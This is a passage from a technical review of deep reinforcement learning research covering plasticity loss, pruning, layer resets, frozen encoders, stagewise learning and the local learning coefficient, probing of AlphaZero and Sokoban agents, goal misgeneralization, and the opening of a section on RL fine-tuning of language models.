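Much of this evidence comes from experiments with changing tasks, shuffled labels or unusually frequent updates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested Double DQN agents under more ordinary conditions, on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They chose a direct test for loss of the ability to learn partly because Gulcehre and colleagues had found only a weak correlation between feature rank and performance.

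Partway through training, they froze the network's last two layers, $h_\theta$, and added two identical copies of a new random set, $h_{\theta'_1}$ and $h_{\theta'_2}$. The output became

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

Only the first copy learns, along with the earlier layers. The two copies cancel out at first, so the injection doesn't immediately change the agent's behaviour. A reset disrupts behaviour and can lead the agent to explore different states. If the score improves after an injection, the old layers were probably limiting the agent. The researchers grouped the games by inspecting learning curves from three runs per game.

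| Effect of injection | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent improvement | 12 | *Phoenix*, *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* |
| Minor improvement | 18 | *Asterix*, *Seaquest* |
| Negligible | 24 | *Pong*, *Freeway* |
| Worse | 3 | *Demon Attack*, *Assault*, *Robotank* |

Loss of plasticity therefore seems to clearly limit ordinary agents in about a fifth of these games. In *Phoenix* and *Assault*, the score had stopped rising. Injection doubled the final score in *Phoenix* but didn't help in *Assault*, where the agent had reached a stage in which enemies come from the sides and had not learned to use actions that had been irrelevant until then. Results from *Demon Attack* suggest that dormant units are not a reliable diagnosis on their own. The share of dormant units rose steadily in DQN agents playing this game, yet new weights made the Double DQN agent worse.

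Limiting the weight norm did not produce the same benefit. Nikishin and colleagues tried six strengths of L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights. The best one barely changed the overall score, and stronger penalties lowered it. This is evidence that weight growth is not the whole explanation, but the penalty may also have harmed learning in other ways, for instance by pushing weights towards zero before the agent had found high rewards.

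The benefit of injection grew with the learning rate and the number of updates per step, and shrank as the network got larger. But large networks can still lose plasticity. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), small versions of the Simba agent kept their plasticity throughout training, while large ones developed more dormant units in the critic and their gradients collapsed. Removing many of the large networks' connections mostly prevented this.

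Remedies can reduce performance at the standard rate of one update per step. In experiments by Kastner and colleagues, plain SAC with layer normalization scored higher at this rate than agents with resets or SingularClip. The remedies became more useful as the update rate rose.

According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. This may partly explain why agents that train on a single task often avoid the severe loss seen in agents that switch between games. But change can be sudden even within a single task, because a new skill can expose the agent to unfamiliar states.

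Randomness in the agent or its environment also affects plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that when PPO policies draw actions from a bell curve, the width of the curve significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents on three control tasks in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. The noise sometimes made agents lose plasticity faster in harder tasks, but could help preserve it in easier ones.

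They also found that the loss was greatest early in training. But in the humanoid experiments by Wu and colleagues, Sample Weight Decay had its main effect in the middle and late stages. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so there is no standard point in training when the loss should be expected. In the hardest noisy tasks, Bordne and Biedenkapp found that instability in temporal-difference learning was a bigger problem than a gradual loss of plasticity.

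## Which parameters and layers the trained agent needs

Agents often leave part of their network unused, but the unused weights may have mattered earlier in training. It is easy to confuse which weights change during training, which ones the finished policy needs, and which ones had to be present for the agent to learn.

How far a weight moves during training doesn't show whether the trained agent needs it, or whether the agent needed it to learn. If a researcher freezes the layers that process the image, their weights never move, but the policy can't use the image without them. Another weight may move far and still be useless because the unit it feeds has become inactive. A weight may also help the agent find its first rewards and later shrink to almost nothing. Deleting it from the finished policy would do no harm, but a new agent without it might never learn.

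Distance measurements show that weights move by unequal amounts, but they don't answer the other two questions. Researchers study those by pruning, which means permanently setting weights to zero.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained on its own from the same initial weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to find such a "winning ticket". The researcher trains the network, deletes the smallest weights, returns the others to their initial values and trains again. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, 33% are left after five rounds, 11% after ten and about 1% after twenty.

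*Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) found winning tickets in RL agents but did not investigate why they work. A ticket could succeed because of its mask (the pattern of kept and deleted weights), the initial values of the kept weights, or the number of weights left in each layer. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) used three controls to separate these explanations.

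| Version | Mask | Initial values | Number of weights left in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | Found by pruning | Original | Found by pruning |
| Shuffled values | Found by pruning | Shuffled within each layer | Found by pruning |
| Shuffled mask | Shuffled within each layer | Shuffled within each layer | Found by pruning |
| Random network | Random | Newly drawn | Random |

Shuffling the initial values usually did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well made performance fall much earlier in pruning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the mask. This held for PPO and DQN agents on tasks including simulated robots and a maze with coins and enemies. The initial values mattered more in convolutional networks, which process images, including those playing Atari games. The Atari evidence is limited, with only five runs per game and 2.5 million frames per round.

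Vischer and colleagues also compared RL with imitation, in which a network learns to copy an expert's action probabilities. They used two small control tasks, Cart-Pole and Acrobot, with 15 runs each, and four simulated robots with 10 runs each. On all six tasks, the RL agents' performance began to fall after less pruning than the imitators' did. Since the smaller imitators could still behave like the expert, the extra weights seem to help RL agents learn rather than being necessary for the final policy.

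Imitation removes exploration, noisy reward signals and changing data at once, so it is unclear which part of RL requires the extra weights. An imitator needs no critic, so the critic may explain some of the difference on the robot tasks, where the researchers pruned both actor and critic. It can't explain the difference on Cart-Pole and Acrobot, where they pruned only the actor.

The masks also showed which observations the agents didn't need. When about 10% of the weights were left, pruning had disconnected some inputs entirely, but agents could still learn to perform as well as full networks. A two-legged walker needed only 11 of its 22 inputs, and a four-legged robot needed 22 of its 28. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pole's angle and angular velocity were enough.

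The initial scale of the weights influences these masks. A common method draws the weights of a layer with $n$ inputs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.04 for a layer with 1,200 inputs, as in the maze task, and 0.18 for one with 64. A single size threshold for the whole network will delete more weights from the wider input layer even before any training. To make irrelevant inputs easier to identify in the small control tasks, Vischer and colleagues made the initial input weights ten times smaller. The number of weights deleted from a layer is thus a poor measure of how much the agent needs that layer. The findings about irrelevant inputs have better support, because new agents learned successfully from the remaining inputs alone.

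### Removing weights during a single run

Iterative pruning is expensive because every round requires a full training run. Gradual pruning deletes the smallest weights during a single run. The usual schedule starts at time $t_0$, 20% of the way through training, and ends at $t_1$, 80% of the way through. If $s_F$ is the final share of weights to be removed, the share removed by time $t$ is

$$s_t = s_F\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\right)^3\right]$$

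With a final share of 95%, the network has lost 55% of its weights after 35% of training and 83% by the halfway point.

*The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) compared gradual pruning with methods that start with a sparse network, which lacks most of the possible connections. One of these methods keeps the same random set of connections throughout training. The others regularly replace the smallest weights with new connections, chosen either at random or where the gradient is largest. The researchers removed 50% to 99% of the weights in DQN agents on 15 Atari games and in SAC and PPO agents on five MuJoCo tasks, with at least ten runs per setting.

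Gradual pruning often gave the best results. In DQN and SAC, networks that replaced connections during training kept their performance on average with up to 90% of their weights removed, although in the game *Qbert* no method matched the full network at any sparsity tested. Networks with a fixed random set of connections did much worse. Choosing new connections by gradient was usually no better than choosing them at random, which Graesser and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients. In some batches, the average gradient was about 1% as large as its standard deviation.

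The critic seems to need more weights than the actor. In SAC, reducing the actor's share of the total weights from 34% to 10% rarely affected performance, but performance dropped when the critic had only 10% to 20%. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found a similar imbalance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where the best results came from 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy network and 256 in the value network. Pruning the two networks by the same percentage can therefore have very different effects.

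Pruning can also improve an agent. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) applied gradual pruning to DQN agents whose 15-layer network was three times the usual width. Across 15 Atari games, removing 90% or 95% of the weights raised the score by 33%, and removing 99% left it about the same. DQN's original, smaller convolutional network gained little. SAC improved on two of five MuJoCo tasks, and agents limited to 100,000 steps of Atari experience did not benefit.

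Obando-Ceron and colleagues then trained a new network with the final mask and the original initial weights. It did worse than both the gradually pruned network and the full one, although it was still improving when training ended at 40 million frames. The remaining weights were therefore enough to represent a good policy, but not to learn it equally well in the same time. Iterative pruning, by contrast, succeeded, perhaps because it retrains the network after every round and uses the result to choose which weights to delete next. The experiments also used different networks, and initial values seem to matter more in convolutional ones.

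In very large networks, even random pruning before training can improve performance. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this with SAC and a related algorithm on four difficult control tasks. Networks with 109 million weights improved as pruning increased to 90%, with returns up to 40% higher than those of unpruned networks, but networks with 4.5 million weights got much worse at high levels of pruning. This difference is less surprising given that 90% pruning leaves the large network with 11 million weights, more than twice as many as the small network had before pruning.

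Periodic resets improved the large full networks but not the large pruned ones. This suggests that the extra connections made learning harder, and that large networks may not depend on any particular set of connections. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models similarly don't depend on a particular set of weights, since RL succeeds with randomly chosen subsets of the weights.

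### What pruning can't reveal about the trajectory

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their final size, not by how far they moved during training. Suppose one weight goes from 0.30 to 0.31 and another from −0.10 to 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the first and deletes the second, although the second moved 15 times as far. The pruning mask also does not show when a weight moved, whether it moved directly to its final value, or whether it was important before it shrank.

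Even a weight's final size can be a misleading measure of its importance. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 4 behaves exactly like one with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, if neither has a bias. Pruning all weights with magnitudes below 0.1 removes the first unit's incoming weight, which disables the unit, but leaves the second unit intact.

Pruning also changes how an agent's remaining weights develop during training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that it lowered the weight norm, reduced the number of dormant units and raised the effective rank of the features. Whether a set of connections is useful can also depend on which weights the agent trains. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five sparse networks on control tasks and found that their ranking changed when the hidden weights were fixed instead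 of learned.

### Resetting and replacing layers

Researchers can test whether a policy needs the changes that training made to a layer by resetting that layer to its initial values and evaluating the policy without further training. *DR3* (2021) applied this test to value networks trained on fixed datasets. With one standard algorithm, resetting almost any layer ruined performance. In earlier work on networks trained by supervised learning, by contrast, the first layers were the most critical, and resetting later layers often did little harm.

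The paper's remedy, also called DR3, penalizes similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs. It made the value networks much less sensitive to resets of their later layers. A layer's importance therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the task.

Resetting one layer at a time can exaggerate the importance of its changes. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1 and end training at 2 and 0.5. The output is the same as before training. Resetting $a$ alone halves the output and resetting $b$ alone doubles it, but resetting both has no effect. Each change seems essential when tested alone only because the other weight has compensated for it. Researchers should therefore also reset groups of layers together.

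Plasticity injection tests whether the old layers are limiting further learning. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied it separately to the actor and the critic on two simulated running tasks with camera images. The results supported the paper's conclusion that loss of plasticity in the critic is the main reason agents that learn from images need so much experience.

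### Freezing the encoder

In agents that learn from images, the first layers form an encoder, which turns each image into a list of features for the later layers. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, stopped training the encoder early while the later layers continued to learn. On control tasks and Atari games, this saved computation without reducing final performance. They attribute this to the encoder's weights settling early. However, they tried several stopping points and reported the best, so the results don't show that it is safe to stop training an encoder at any early point.

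The encoder doesn't always have to learn from rewards. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the encoder learned only from an unsupervised objective that compared images from nearby moments. The agents did at least as well as ordinary ones on all six control tasks. They matched ordinary agents in five of eight Atari games but did worse in others, including *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*.

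An agent can learn with an encoder that is never trained. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with a frozen random encoder that produced 3,136 features, followed by a trainable layer of 64 ReLU units. Some agents became expert at *Pong* with three or fewer active units in that layer. With three active units, only 9,408 of the layer's 200,704 incoming weights lead to them.

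Norton tested whether the agents needed these units by setting their outputs to zero, and the score in *Pong* fell to the lowest possible value. This test is weak because the other units produced almost no output, so zeroing the active ones effectively switched off the whole layer. Removing the active units one at a time would better show how many the policy needs.

The paper interpreted the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew this conclusion after finding that the number depends on how far the layer's inputs lie from zero. If $x$ is the list of inputs, the offset is

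$$\text{offset} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}}$$

A large offset means the inputs form a tight group far from zero. A randomly initialized unit is then likely to be active for every screen or for none, and a unit that is active for none can't learn. *Pong* has a bright, mostly unchanging background, which gave the encoder's features a median offset of 27.5.

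Subtracting the average screen from the images raised the number of active units in *Pong* from 3–6 to 59–63. It also let every agent with a frozen encoder reach a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on ordinary screens. Without the subtraction, none reached that score in 50 million steps. Much of the benefit of training the encoder in *Pong* may therefore come from reducing the offset, which trained encoders also did early in training. But the subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, and Norton did not separate the two effects.

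In *Breakout*, the subtraction kept more units active but did not clearly improve scores. The average score over training stayed at least 200 points below that of an agent with a trained encoder, so training the encoder must provide more than centred inputs in this game. The features may need to be specific to the game, which would fit the poor results in *Breakout* when the encoder did not learn from rewards. Agents with frozen encoders can still play well, however. In much longer runs with no random repetition of actions, three such agents scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder.

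## Plateaus, sudden transitions and the complexity of the learned policy

An agent's score often stays flat for a long time and then climbs quickly. Even the two-action agent does this, because at first it rarely tries the rewarded action. In a larger network, a jump in the score could also mean that training has replaced one way of solving the task with another. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have also examined how regret varies around an agent's weights, the activations of its hidden units and its behaviour at successive checkpoints.

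### Three policies in one training run

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues studied a task small enough for exact calculation in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026, revised in November to correct one assumption). The task is a simplified version of one from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A mouse has to reach a piece of cheese on a 13 by 13 grid with walls along the border. If it arrives after $T$ steps, it earns $\gamma^{T-1}$. The cheese can be anywhere in a share $\alpha$ of the episodes, and is in the top-left corner in the rest.

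The network has 15 convolutional layers and roughly 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it with plain REINFORCE and no critic, so the training involved no bootstrapping. Because the task has only 14,520 states, they could calculate each checkpoint's exact regret, the gap between its average return and the best possible average return.

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, most agents went through three phases. The table lists the returns the mouse would earn by following each policy exactly, without running out of time.

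| Phase | Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.35 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 0.49 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0.86 |

To detect the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues listed the probabilities of the four moves in every state, then measured the Euclidean distance from this list to the nearest policy that fits a phase's description. They counted a checkpoint as in a phase if this distance was less than 15% of its maximum. For thresholds between 8% and 16%, the measured time between entering Phase 2 and entering Phase 3 varied by no more than 25%. With higher thresholds, the method detected Phase 2 too early.

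The phases depend on the training data. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, the agent has no reason to favour the corner, and the intermediate phases disappear. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent learns to go there and ignores cheese elsewhere.

A higher discount factor delays the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse is ten squares to its right in the top row. A mouse in Phase 1 wastes about half its moves bumping into the top wall. With $\gamma = 0.98$, its average return is 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the direct route. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are 0.83 and 0.91, so the agent has less to gain from learning the direct route. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs which, for $\alpha = 0.5$, predicts the transition at about 670 updates with $\gamma = 0.97$ and about 1,670 with $\gamma = 0.99$. With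 $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped Phase 2.

### The local learning coefficient

The phases describe behaviour. To see what was happening in weight space, the researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely the weights must be set for the agent to keep its performance. Take all the weight settings close to a solution, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of those whose regret is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

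$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the regret depends on a single weight as $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ while $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the regret is $w^4$, the same calculation gives 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the regret adds nothing. Curvature can't make this last distinction, since both $w^4$ and a useless weight have zero curvature at $w = 0$.

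When weights affect the regret independently, their contributions to the LLC add up. A network whose 200,000 weights each contributed a $w^2$ term to the regret would have an LLC of 100,000. Real networks have far lower values, because many combinations of weights hardly affect what the network does. A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple in the sense that it puts few constraints on the weights.

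Nobody can calculate the LLC of such a network exactly. Elliott and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly around a checkpoint, with a pull back towards it and a pull towards lower regret. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = 1000 \times (\text{average regret nearby} - \text{regret at the checkpoint})$$

where 1,000 is a setting they chose. Each estimate used five random walks of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes for one checkpoint. The method is therefore much more expensive than measuring a weight norm.

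### Complexity rises as regret falls

Over 25 runs, the mean LLC was 28 (standard deviation 6) in Phase 1, 126 (47) in Phase 2 and 329 (85) in Phase 3. The LLC rose quickly at each transition while the regret dropped, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

The estimates are probably more useful for comparing checkpoints than as exact values. An LLC of 329 means that the nearby weights earned 0.33 less on average than the checkpoint, which had a return of 0.86, so they performed about as well as a Phase 2 policy. The neighbourhood is therefore fairly wide, whereas the LLC is defined for an extremely small one.

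The LLC might also just be another measure of regret. Elliott and colleagues tested for a straight-line relationship between the two across the phases and rejected it ($p = 0.0001$), but this doesn't rule out a curved one. Better evidence that they differ comes from Phase 3, at the end of training, when the LLC gradually fell in every run although the policy and the regret hardly changed. The weights were therefore still reorganizing after the agent had learned the task. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

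Growing logits could produce a similar fall. At a logit difference of 4.6, an action has a probability of 0.99, and a disturbance that lowers the difference by 2 reduces the probability to 0.93. At a difference of 6.9, the same disturbance reduces it only from 0.999 to 0.993. An agent that becomes more certain of its moves is thus less sensitive to small weight changes, even if it still represents the task the same way. Measuring the logits alongside the LLC would help separate the two explanations.

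The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77 across these stages, with no jumps at the transitions and no fall in Phase 3. The weights may have moved much farther than this 10% rise suggests. If all the movement was perpendicular to the initial weights, they ended about 32 units from where they started, almost half their initial norm.

### Why a simpler policy can come first

Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the phases with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After $n$ episodes, the probability of weights $w$ is proportional to

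$$\varphi(w)\, e^{-nG_n(w)}$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is the starting probability and $G_n(w)$ is the regret estimated from the $n$ episodes.

Consider the region around a solution with regret $G$ and LLC $\lambda$. Weights there lose most of their probability if their regret exceeds the solution's by much more than $1/n$. By the definition of the LLC, the remaining weights fill a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's total probability is then roughly proportional to $e^{-nG}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this probability, called the free energy, is

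$$F_n \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

and the learner favours the region where it is lowest. The cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore win at first and lose later. The two policies are level at a critical sample size $n^*$ given by

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{LLC gap}}{\text{regret gap}}$$

The LLC gap between Phases 1 and 2 is 98. If the regret gap is 0.1, the ratio of the LLC gap to the regret gap is 980 and $n^*$ is about 8,900.

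| Episodes | Extra cost of complexity | Saving in regret | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 677 | 100 | Simple |
| 8,900 | 891 | 890 | About level |
| 10,000 | 903 | 1,000 | Complex |

At 10,000 episodes, the free energies differ by 97 in favor of the complex policy. Since free energy is a logarithm, the complex policy is $e^{97}$ times as probable as the simple one. A slow change in the balance between regret and complexity can therefore produce an abrupt switch. A smaller regret gap delays the switch. With a gap of 0.01, $n^*$ would be about 114,000.

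### How far the theory applies

The proof concerns the Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how the learner's probabilities relate to the path of a network trained by gradient updates, which starts from one set of weights and changes them in small steps.

The difference seems to matter here. From the returns in the first table, the regret gap is about 0.14 between Phases 1 and 2, and 0.37 between Phases 2 and 3. With the measured LLCs, the Bayesian learner would prefer Phase 2 to Phase 1 after about 6,100 episodes, but it would already prefer Phase 3 to Phase 2 after about 4,600. It would therefore skip Phase 2 and switch from Phase 1 to Phase 3 at about 5,000 episodes, whereas the real agents spent a long time in Phase 2. The theory correctly predicts the move from simple policies to complex ones, but in this case it doesn't explain the middle stage.

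A lack of exploration could hold the agent in Phase 2 even without any preference for simple policies. In this phase, the agent almost never moves right or down, so it rarely discovers that these moves lead to reward when the cheese is in those directions.

The theory also assumes that no episode can turn out better than the best policy's average result from the same starting state. Deterministic environments meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. A slot machine violates it because a lucky pull pays more than the average. For policies that are only local minima of the regret, the free-energy formula requires another condition, which must be checked case by case. Phase 1 may not even be a local minimum, since the agent could improve just by no longer walking into walls.

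The experiments cover one small task, one type of network and one learning rule. They are good evidence that the LLC can detect stages in that setting, but they do not show what happens in agents with critics, replay buffers or random environments.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Larger agents also learn in a recognizable order. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined checkpoints taken over a million training steps. AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns chess by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict the winner and to match the moves chosen by a tree search.

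The researchers used linear probes, simple models trained to predict a chess concept from the activations of one layer. The concepts ranged from whether a player has both bishops to the overall evaluation by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They used the same positions from human games for every checkpoint, so any improvement in a probe's predictions had to come from a change in the network.

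Probes predicted Stockfish's evaluation poorly until about 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, probes of the middle layers explained over 75% of its variance, and accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 steps. The timing was much the same in a second training run.

McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, became important at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important later, from about 32,000 steps.

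The network's opening moves changed over a similar period. It initially gave four common replies to 1. e4 a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four moves out of twenty. After 25,000 steps, their share rose quickly to 80%. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. He also thought the version from 32,000 steps evaluated material much better than the one from 16,000.

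The timing of transitions depends partly on the training settings. AlphaZero's learning rate started at 0.2 and fell after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps, tenfold each time. The first tenth of training therefore accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, which let the weights change far more early on. But the schedule doesn't explain the burst in opening knowledge, because the learning rate was constant during it.

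Agents that learn in a similar order can still end up with different policies. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply for Black, while the other two gave at least 85% to another. McGrath and colleagues note that the choice makes little theoretical difference. A difference between two agents' final weights may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice between similarly good moves rather than a difference in skill.

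### Planning in Sokoban agents

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined probes with interventions. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. It had no built-in model of the game, but its network had a memory and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

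For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They predicted far better from the network's activations than from the raw board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, and the agent sometimes replaced a short route that couldn't work with a longer one that could.

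To test whether the routes affected behaviour, the researchers added the probes' directions to the activations in levels that offered a short path and a long one. The agent normally takes the short path. The intervention made it solve the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. Making it push a box along a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations to choose its actions.

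Bush and colleagues then examined checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of the 250-million-step run. The routes became readable early in this period. At about the same time, the agent began to solve more levels when made to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Both changes probably depend on the same planning process, since the routes also became more accurate during the wait.

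The probes may also have become more accurate partly because the agent became more consistent. They predict what the agent will do next, and an untrained agent acts almost at random, so its future moves are hard to predict from any representation. The benefit from waiting is harder to explain this way.

### From activations and behaviour to weights

Activations depend on both the weights and the input. If activations change for a fixed input, the weights must have changed, but this doesn't show how far or in which direction. Bush and colleagues collected new games from every checkpoint, so some of the change they measured may come from differences in the game states rather than in the weights.

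A representation can be well organized without training. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) studied a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object. They projected the hidden activations of its policy onto three dimensions. In agents that learned from images, states with similar rewards moved closer together between episodes 5,000 and 10,000, and success rates also began to rise after episode 5,000. McInroe and colleagues concluded that an organized representation is a prerequisite for good decisions. But their checkpoints were 5,000 episodes apart, too far to show which change came first.

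Agents that received a compressed version of the image had an organized representation before training, when their policy weights were entirely random, so the structure came from the compressed input. The ordering of states by reward may also partly reflect their order in time, because successive states in a successful episode look alike and the reward rises as the gripper approaches the object.

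In a harder version of the task, where the object's position varied, the representation of an agent that learned from images collapsed, with all states mapped to the same point. The collapse happened within the first 5,000 episodes, and the agent never learned to pick up the object. Activations can therefore reveal a failure that the success rate alone wouldn't explain, though they don't identify which weights caused it.

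Sudden changes in behaviour don't require sudden changes in the weights. Suppose a policy starts with 20 equally likely moves, and the logit of one of them rises steadily by 1 every 2,500 updates. That move's probability climbs from 13% to 89% between updates 2,500 and 12,500. A small change in the weights can also change the return sharply if it crosses a reward cliff. In the gridworld, the weight norm rose smoothly through every transition.

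Overall scores can also hide separate changes in different situations. *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short forum post, shows a network learning to guide a mouse through mazes. The network learned to avoid different walls at different times, so it can't have been applying one rule to the squares next to the mouse. Each part of the maze may have had its own small transition, which an average over many mazes would smooth out.

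### When the agent keeps the simpler goal

If an agent in the gridworld stopped training in Phase 2, it would still run competently to the corner but miss much of the cheese. This resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with PPO agents in ProcGen games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In *CoinRun*, the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

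The critic had learned something different from the actor, and a single label such as "the agent's goal" can hide this difference. The critic gave high values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic predicted the highest value just before the wall.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn the wrong goal when it coincides with the intended one in training and is easier to learn. They tested agents after training, so their experiments don't show whether the wrong goal was left over from an earlier stage. The gridworld shows how it could be. If the cheese is always in the corner, Phases 2 and 3 have the same regret, so the simpler one has the lower free energy however long training lasts.

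A few informative episodes can change this. In *CoinRun*, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the gridworld, the regret gap between Phases 2 and 3 is proportional to $\alpha$. If the LLC gap stays the same, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.02 raises the critical sample size from about 4,600 episodes to about 200,000. When informative episodes are rarer, the learner needs far more data before they outweigh the added complexity.

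The training objective can also give rare situations more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes its average return, but not when it minimizes its worst expected regret across environments. An agent that always runs to the corner may have low average regret if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, but its regret in those rare levels is large. In gridworld experiments, existing methods that choose training levels by regret were more robust than random level selection, although they didn't always find the policy that minimizes worst expected regret.

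Measurements at nearby weights might reveal a change of goal that doesn't show up in the training score. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where agents in Phases 2 and 3 both earn the maximum return. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope when the agent moved from one phase to the other. But it varied much more between runs than the ordinary estimate, so it isn't yet a reliable test.

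## How reinforcement learning changes the weights of language models, and how to compare them with ordinary agents

A language model already performs well when RL begins. Pretraining on large amounts of text has taught it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In many cases, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers has also taught it to respond to questions. RL then treats the model as a policy. The state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the reward usually comes once the answer is complete. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by running the code the model wrote.

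Many of these models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a closely related algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and bases each answer's advantage on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It uses no critic and no bootstrapping, so it lacks one major cause of weight drift in conventional agents.

### Most stored weights stay the same

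*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The share of weights that did not change, called update sparsity, was 68.5% to 96% after RL and 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The RL changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, although the normalization layers hardly changed. On average, the matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

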